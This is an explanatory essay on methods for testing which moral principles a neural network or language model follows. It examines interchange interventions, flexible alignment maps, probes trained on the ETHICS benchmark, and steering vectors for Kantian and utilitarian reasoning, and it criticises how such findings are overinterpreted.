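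These totals include explanations that differ very little. The paper lists 24 readings of one circuit, and the first two assign the same gates to every neuron except the last. On one reading, the last neuron reverses its first input and doesn't use its second. On the other, it returns 1 only if its first input is 0 and its second is 1. The readings differ only when both inputs are 0, and the listed gates imply that this never happens when the network runs normally. Setting both inputs to 0 by hand, which is a crossed intervention, could eliminate one of the readings, but the network's response to a state it never reaches by itself may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

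Rule A raises a similar problem if its weight on consent is 4, because it then gives the same twelve verdicts as Rule B. Suppose a network computes Rule A's sum, and a researcher proposes an algorithm for Rule B with the intermediate variable "harm without consent". The researcher maps sums of 2 or more to "yes" and lower sums to "no". Replacing the base case's sum with the source case's then gives the verdict that Rule B predicts for all 144 pairs of cases, so the network passes the test for Rule B perfectly even though it contains no veto.

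Méloux and colleagues say that one may reasonably accept such ambiguity if each explanation predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. If a unique explanation is needed, they think that preferring the simplest one won't be enough, and they suggest stricter causal criteria and several independent kinds of test. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from these small networks, but say that someone would have to show why. For moral rules, accepting several explanations works as long as they agree on every case that will arise. The sum and the veto give different answers at a harm of 3, so anyone who expects such cases has to choose between them.

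### What a flexible map can find

The problem becomes much worse if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that at every layer some hidden state leads to each possible output. Intuitively, each hidden state then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complex map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output, and select a hidden state that makes the network give that output.

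The paper also reports experiments with trained maps. In a small network that solved the task with two pairs, rotations located the algorithm's variables well in the early layers but much less well in the third. A flexible non-linear map was nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, so the layers no longer appeared to differ. This kind of map also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

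In another experiment, language models had to complete a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The correct completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The maps must therefore have supplied much of the computation that appeared to be in the models.

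Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. Researchers who permit only linear maps may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, but if they permit any map, they can confirm any algorithm.

### Restricting the map

The obvious answer is to allow only linear maps unless there is a reason to allow others. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and as the model trained, their accuracy roughly followed the model's. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

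*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. This happens when one direction in the hidden states distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction controls the output, because a linear map can join the two.

For example, a network might have two internal numbers, x and y. Here x is 1 if the text mentions consent and 0 if not, and y determines the verdict, which is "wrong" if y is positive. The network never uses x. For a harmful act, y is 1 with or without consent, so the verdict is always "wrong". A researcher then defines a new variable, u = y − 2x, and keeps x as the other coordinate.

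| | x | y | u = y − 2x | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: no consent | 0 | 1 | 1 | wrong |
| Source: consent | 1 | 1 | −1 | wrong |
| Base with u from the source | 0 | −1 | −1 | permissible |

Replacing u changes the verdict to "permissible" only because u carries information about consent into the number that controls the verdict. The change could be mistaken for evidence that the network has learned that consent cancels harm. In this example, the ordinary verdicts reveal the mistake, because the intact network classifies the act as wrong even with consent. They wouldn't reveal it if the network reached the right verdicts through a different computation.

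Sutter and colleagues found such a case in a model doing addition. The algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and adding 18 and 11 does not, so copying the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations, but they found it using a slightly more flexible linear map. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1 per cent to 98.8 per cent when they removed the two dimensions identified by the map, and stayed at about 99.1 per cent when they removed two random dimensions instead. The identified dimensions could therefore control the answer, but the model hardly needed them to add. The researchers note that a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not normally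 rely much on these dimensions.

They also produced a variable for a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. A plot of the two dimensions showed that this variable was spurious, because sentences with masculine and feminine subjects were separated along a different direction from the one that changed the verb. For real subject-verb agreement, unaltered sentences already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding verb forms. A researcher who claims to have found a variable for consent in a network's moral verdicts could make both checks, by removing the supposed variable and by seeing where unaltered cases fall.

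### New cases and rival rules

A map that captures how the network works should also succeed on inputs it hasn't seen. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The same flexible maps did generalize to new examples with familiar names, even in random networks, so it matters how the test set differs from the training set.

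New stories with the same combinations of features used to train the map would be a weak test of a moral rule. For a stronger test, the researcher would train the map without any case of grave harm with consent, then test it on those cases, where Rules A and B disagree. The researcher should fix the map and write down the prediction before running the network on them.

Comparing competing algorithms under equal conditions also helps. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms for the task with two pairs. One computed both comparisons, another computed only the first pair's comparison before the final answer, and the third copied the first object. The copying algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, but further experiments suggested that the object's identity was present in the hidden states and that the flexible map was too small to extract it. Both low and high scores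 can therefore reflect the map's capacity rather than whether the network implements the algorithm.

Interchange accuracy, like accuracy on verdicts, can be high even when the tested rule differs from the network's rule on important cases. If a network runs Rule A and a researcher tests Rule B by swapping harm between all pairs of the twelve cases, Rule B still scores 83 per cent, although it fails every swap that produces grave harm with consent. Researchers can expose this disagreement by choosing pairs on which the rival rules differ. They can also run the same search on a network with random weights to measure how much accuracy the map can produce on its own.

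### When a judgment of intent depends on harm

All of these tests treat harm, intent and consent as separate inputs, but the Knobe effect suggests they may not be. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good, even when the agent's attitude is the same in both cases.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested three language models for this effect. It used 80 scenarios, half with bad side effects and half with good ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and doesn't care. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. Each model gave 283 ratings per scenario both before and after finetuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions.

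The table shows the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones:

| Model | Pretrained | Finetuned | Lowest gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The gap grew after finetuning in all three models. In an earlier study, 22 people judged 20 of the scenarios, and their judgments showed a gap of 3.15, which the researchers treat only as a rough comparison.

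To locate the effect, Raimondi and colleagues ran the same scenario through the pretrained and finetuned versions of a model. At one layer, they replaced the finetuned model's hidden state with the pretrained model's, then let the finetuned model continue. They repeated this for each layer, and at some middle-to-late layers the replacement almost eliminated the gap. They conclude that finetuning encodes the effect in a small set of layers.

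Replacing the hidden state at layer 15 with the pretrained one discards what finetuning changed in all of the first 15 layers, because a hidden state carries the results of every layer before it. A gap near zero shows that the remaining finetuned layers don't recreate the effect from the pretrained state, but it doesn't show that the effect is located in layer 15. A model that gave every scenario the same rating would also have no gap. Average scores on four general tests fell by only about one percentage point, which is evidence against widespread damage. But individual scores changed more, and Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, dropped from 56 to 46 per cent.

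The behavioural result still matters for combination rules. Suppose a network applies Rule A, but sets intent to 1 whenever an agent knowingly causes harm, even as a side effect. Raising harm from 0 to 1 in the text of such a case adds 3 to the sum, 2 directly and 1 through intent. A researcher who assumed intent had stayed at 0 would give harm a weight of 3 instead of 2. They could also predict the wrong verdict in cases where intent decides whether the sum reaches the threshold, such as a harm of 0.5 without consent.

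A crossed intervention could separate harm's direct effect on the verdict from its effect through the representation of intent. The researcher would raise harm and let the representation of intent respond, then raise harm again while holding intent at its original value. In this example, the sum would rise by 3 in the first run and by 2 in the second. To complete the comparison, the researcher would also change intent alone. Raimondi and colleagues asked the models only whether side effects were intentional, not whether the acts were wrong, so it remains unclear whether the inflated ratings of intent affect the models' moral verdicts.

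Their study did not intervene on harm and intent independently, because replacing a whole hidden state changes both features along with everything else. Yu and colleagues intervened on one direction at a time, as did Reblitz-Richardson. None of these studies changed two moral features both separately and together in the same case, so none measured an interaction between them inside a language model.

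## How a located feature comes to be read as a principle, and when it is evidence for one

Researchers sometimes name probes and steering directions after whole moral theories. A probe detects only what distinguishes the examples in its training data, so a "utilitarianism probe" may not detect utilitarian reasoning.

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) asked whether models represent ethical theories separately or reduce them all to one scale of acceptability. They used ETHICS, a benchmark whose five subsets are named deontology (the view that duties and rules determine what is right), utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense. They trained a separate linear probe for each subset at every layer of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

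### Five probes and their disagreements

In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe was the most accurate, at about 95 per cent, and the utilitarianism probe the least, at about 84 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model encodes character more readily than outcomes, but the two accuracies have different baselines. ETHICS gives five traits for each virtue scenario, only one of which fits, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right 80 per cent of the time if the researchers kept those proportions. Guessing on the utilitarianism questions would be right only 50 per cent of the time.

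The researchers also tested each probe on the other subsets. The deontology probe got 67 per cent of the virtue questions right, while the commonsense probe got 51 per cent of the justice questions right, which is close to chance. They conclude that the model has no single good–bad dimension, because a probe that detected one would transfer equally well to every subset.

The questions don't support such a strong conclusion. A virtue question asks whether a trait fits a behaviour, and the right answer is "yes" both when "polite" describes a kind act and when "rude" describes an unkind one. Even a perfect detector of good and bad acts would do badly on these questions. The 67 per cent score is also hard to interpret because, if the questions kept their original proportions of "yes" and "no" answers, a probe that ignored the scenario and answered "no" 78 per cent of the time would do equally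 well.

To study conflict, Xu and colleagues applied the deontology and utilitarianism probes to the same scenarios. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two probes give for a positive answer, the conflict score is

C = |p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂), where c = 2|p − 0.5|.

Here c is a probe's confidence. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, both confidences are 0.8 and the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the utilitarianism probe's confidence is 0, so the score is 0.

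The researchers then had three of the models answer each scenario ten times. They measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if all ten agree and 1 if they split evenly between two options. Scenarios with more conflict tended to have higher entropy in all three models. The correlations were between 0.29 and 0.36, so the conflict score accounts for about 8 to 13 per cent of the variance in entropy.

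Xu and colleagues acknowledge that difficult scenarios could cause both the conflict and the varying answers. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that duty and welfare support different answers. Every ETHICS scenario belongs to one subset, so at least one of the two probes is always judging a kind of question it wasn't trained on. In the transfer tests, probes stayed confident on such questions even when they were wrong.

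The researchers added results from further checks after submitting the paper. When they rephrased scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with their earlier ones, so the probes partly depended on the wording of the benchmark's templates. Steering along the probe directions changed whether a model preferred answer A or B, but didn't make its moral judgments more accurate. Since every prompt ends with a choice between (A) and (B), the probes may partly have learned which letter the model was about to give.

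### What the ETHICS labels record

Even a probe that passed these checks would detect only what its labels record. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples, most written by crowd workers.

| Subset | What the label records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | a reason for no longer giving someone the usual treatment |
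| Virtue | whether a trait fits a character's behaviour | "polite" fits a man who holds a lift door open |
| Deontology | whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | refusing to walk a dog because it had a walk 30 minutes ago |
| Utilitarianism | which of two experiences is more pleasant for the person who has them | eating a sour apple is more pleasant than eating a laundry capsule |
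| Commonsense | whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | breaking into a building |

Utilitarianism judges acts by total welfare, but the utilitarianism labels only compare how pleasant two experiences are for one person, so they involve no total and no judgment of right or wrong. Someone who believes that duties override welfare would still agree that the apple is better than the laundry capsule. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark, describes the task more modestly, as a test of whether a model can judge human well-being.

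A utilitarian can also accept the deontology labels. If the dog has just had a walk, another one will do it little good, so she would find the excuse reasonable too. A network that follows either theory could therefore contain all the information that both probes use.

Hendrycks and colleagues also left out ambiguous dilemmas and discarded scenarios on which annotators disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases in which moral theories give different verdicts. The researchers say that a model needs to know the morally relevant factors that each theory emphasizes. This is a claim about features, and it fits the benchmark's labels well.

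One of their examples shows how little we can infer about a principle from a single verdict. They trained RoBERTa-large, an early language model, to score the pleasantness of scenarios, then gave it a trolley problem in which pulling a lever kills one person instead of three. Pulling the lever scored −4.6 and not pulling it scored −7.9, which they describe as in keeping with utilitarianism. But the same model scored "Everyone on Earth died" higher than a severe car accident involving the narrator, which a function that tracked total well-being would not do.

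### Labels for written reasoning

Researchers can also take labels from a model's own reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics, and two theories that base morality on agreement between people.

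In the three models of the main experiment, the leading theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time. It stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18 per cent of answers. But many of these changes may be small. The leading theory most often had about 35 points, when an even division would give it 20, so a slight shift in how the points are divided can put a different theory in the lead.

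Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict the division of points from the hidden state at the end of each step. The probes' error was 17 to 22 per cent lower than that of always predicting the typical division for that step, so they detected something about the particular text. But the labels are GPT-OSS-120B's classifications of reasoning that the first model had just written, so a probe could predict them by detecting words such as "duty" and "consequences". Human annotators largely agreed with the classifications, which is evidence that the classifications describe the text well, but not that the theories produced the verdict.

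The study also found that a probe read the theories best at layer 63 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 in Qwen2.5-72B, while the estimated effect of steering was largest at layers 6 and 1, respectively. The researchers estimated this effect by changing stored activations without running the rest of the network. They also steered the models as they wrote. Qwen's answers were more accurate when they stayed with one theory, and steering increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points. In Llama, steering erased an advantage of 1.3 points. Part of these changes could come from the lower numerical precision at which the researchers ran the steered models.

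### How the inference goes wrong

The mistaken inference from a feature to a principle has three steps:

1. **Taking a dataset's name for its content.** A probe predicts which experience is more pleasant. Because the dataset has the name "utilitarianism", the researcher reports that the model represents utilitarianism.
2. **Taking readability for use.** The probe is accurate, so the researcher assumes that the model relies on this information when it judges acts.
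3. **Taking successful steering for a known weight.** Adding the direction changes the output, and the researcher treats the size of the change as the importance that the model gives to utilitarian considerations.

A detector of pleasant experiences can end up being treated as evidence that a model is largely utilitarian. In the ETHICS study, steering along the probe directions did not improve moral accuracy, which illustrates the difference between reading a feature from a model and the model using it. Even when steering works, the effect may not come from the moral theory the direction is named after.

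Xu and Sun (2026) tested this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* by comparing Kantian and utilitarian directions in three models. They built each direction by taking the model's hidden states under an instruction to apply the theory and subtracting its hidden states under a neutral instruction. They then steered the models on new situations, and a language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory.

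Let K(v) and U(v) be the Kantian and utilitarian scores when the researchers steer with direction v. With v₁ as the Kantian direction and v₂ as the utilitarian one, the measure of specificity is

½ × [K(v₁) − K(v₂) + U(v₂) − U(v₁)].

This number is positive if each direction promotes its own theory more than the other direction does, and zero if the two directions are interchangeable.

Telling a model to apply one theory raised the score for that theory and lowered the other, moving the two apart by 0.75 to 1 point. The steering directions changed both scores in the same way. Their specificity was below 1/12 at every steering strength in the main experiment, and sometimes the Kantian and utilitarian directions produced identical responses.

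The way the researchers built the directions explains this result. Both instructions differ from the neutral one in that they ask for an ethical theory at all and in that they ask for a particular one. The directions can be written as v₁ = s + d and v₂ = s − d, where s is the part they share and d is the part that separates them. Only 5 to 8 per cent of each direction's squared length came from d, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between the two directions. The shared part resembled the direction for a general request to apply some ethical theory. Directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared much less, and the same test did separate them at a higher strength.

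Xu and Sun scored the responses' reasoning rather than their verdicts, so their experiment doesn't show how steering affects moral decisions. The abstract of *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a related pattern across 13 models, in which different moral systems have distinct directions that can causally substitute for one another.

Even a direction that separates two theories may not measure how much each counts. *Where Paths Split* (2026) steers models between utilitarian and deontological reasoning to match preference weights that a user chooses. It measures the result by having the model begin its reasoning with "From a … perspective" and recording the probability that the model fills the gap with "utilitarian" or "deontological". A weight of 0.7 measured this way is the probability of a word, so it doesn't specify how much welfare would justify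 breaking a promise. Xu and Sun found that a similar direction between the two theories, applied at one layer and at its natural strength, changed free-text answers only about a tenth as much as an explicit instruction did.

### How recent papers word their conclusions

Several recent papers explicitly guard against the full mistake, so it would be unfair to call it routine. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked models about the same acts in two ways, one beginning "Given the social rule that" and the other "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". A probe distinguished the two versions perfectly on the benchmark's own templates. In one model, steering along the probe's direction shifted the answers more than twice as much as steering along two random directions.

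But on 32 newly worded questions, the probe got only 19 right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 19 per cent of the time. A simple keyword detector got 24 right. When Shi trained the probe without the ETHICS deontology questions and tested it on them, its accuracy was 52 per cent. Both versions of those questions begin with nearly the same words, so the probe seems to rely heavily on wording. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) also raises the possibility that components that change moral answers respond to a cue word rather than to moral content.

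Shi therefore avoids calling the paper's directions "deontological" and "utilitarian", explaining that such a model has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory".

Other papers use stronger language in places. Xu and colleagues write that Mistral-7B "preserves distinct deontological and utilitarian subspaces", but they say in their limitations section that the probes may instead detect how each dataset was constructed. Huang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning is grounded in identifiable representations, but say that their probing results do not predict their steering results. *Where Paths Split* describes places in a network where the model "effectively chooses" between a deontological and a utilitarian perspective.

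*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) uses the boldest wording, saying that its model "can learn general moral principles". The model is a small transformer, with 104,000 parameters, trained on people's choices in trolley-style dilemmas from the Moral Machine dataset. It predicted 77 per cent of the choices correctly, but, as with Rules A and B, quite different rules could do equally well.

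### When a feature is evidence for a principle

A feature can still be good evidence about which principle a network follows, mainly by ruling some principles out. Rule B needs information about consent, so a network that never uses that information can't be following Rule B, however well the rule predicts its verdicts on some set of questions. Utilitarianism needs some measure of how everyone fares. If changing a network's representation of other people's welfare never affects its verdicts, utilitarianism is a poor explanation of them.

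Finding that a network uses a feature also supports the principles that need it, but it supports all of them equally. Suppose a network follows one of four rules that are equally likely at first: Rule A, Rule B, one that considers only harm and one that considers only intent. Conclusive evidence that the network uses consent eliminates the harm-only and intent-only rules and raises the probabilities of Rules A and B from 25 to 50 per cent each.

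A complete list of the features a network uses could separate some families of moral theories without any information about how those features are weighed, because four of Dietrich and List's six distinctions concern which properties matter. Sometimes one feature would be enough. In one sense, a theory is agent-neutral if none of its relevant properties depends on who the agent is. A network's theory is not agent-neutral in this sense if its judgments depend on whether the person choosing is the one who kills. Establishing that only welfare matters is much harder, because it requires showing that the network uses no other feature.

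Some features on such a list might only indicate what matters, like the rain in Schwarz's umbrella example. A utilitarian network might use information about broken promises because they tend to disappoint people. To find out whether the promise matters in itself, a researcher could change the network's representation of the promise while holding its representation of everyone's welfare fixed. If the verdict still changes, it depends on more than represented welfare. If it no longer changes, the promise was only an indicator of welfare in those cases.

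In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined 54 moral prompts with a tool that lists active neurons and describes what each responds to. Only about 5 per cent of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. They warn against concluding that ethical considerations played a small role, because medical, legal or numerical features can carry the information that a moral judgment needs. A list of only the features with moral names could therefore leave out most of what the network uses.

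They also distinguish between how common such neurons are, how highly the neurons rank, what the model answers, and what causes its answer. They made no interventions, so they didn't measure the last of these. They propose calling a model "mechanistically aligned" on a class of problems if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its moral conclusions even when the wording varies. A network that followed Rule A and one that followed Rule B could both meet this standard, since both rules use harm and consent.

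### When a missing feature is informative

Failing to find a feature is strong evidence that a network doesn't use it only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose there is an even chance that a network uses consent. A test detects consent 90 per cent of the time when the network uses it, and wrongly reports it 10 per cent of the time when the network doesn't. A negative result then lowers the probability that the network uses consent from 50 to 10 per cent. If the test detects consent only 30 per cent of the time when the network uses it, a negative result lowers the probability only to 44 per cent.

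The choice of cases affects this detection rate. Under both Rule A and Rule B, consent never changes the verdict when there is no harm, so a researcher who tested consent only on harmless acts would find no effect, however many cases they ran. The test has to include cases where the principle implies that the feature changes the verdict, such as moderate harm with and without consent.

The intervention also has to work. For consent, a researcher could check this by asking the model whether the affected person agreed. If the intervention changes this answer but never the moral verdict, that is much stronger evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on consent than if neither answer changed. Dasdan and colleagues likewise call for checks that an intervention worked, controls for general disruption, and enough precision to detect the predicted effect.

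An ordinary significance test can't establish that an effect is absent, because noisy data can hide one. Xu and Sun used an equivalence test instead. Before the main experiment, they set 1/12 as the smallest difference that would be useful in practice. For every combination of method and strength, they showed that the upper limit of the plausible range for specificity was less than two-thirds of that margin. Researchers studying consent could do the same by deciding in advance how large a shift in the log odds of "wrong" would matter.

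Their experiment is good evidence that the directions they built don't separate Kantian from utilitarian reasoning, but the models did separate the two when given explicit instructions. Steering with d alone, at several times its natural strength, also recovered 25% to 40% of the effect of an instruction. Someone who tested only the original directions could have concluded that the models don't distinguish between the theories. A claim that a network doesn't use a feature therefore needs tests at several layers and with several methods, including some that can detect nonlinear representations.

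Showing that a list of features is complete is even harder, because tests on known features cannot rule out one that nobody has thought of. But researchers can look for signs that a list is incomplete. For example, a list might contain only harm, intent and consent. If a network represents two cases as having the same values for all three but consistently gives them different verdicts, it must be using something else.
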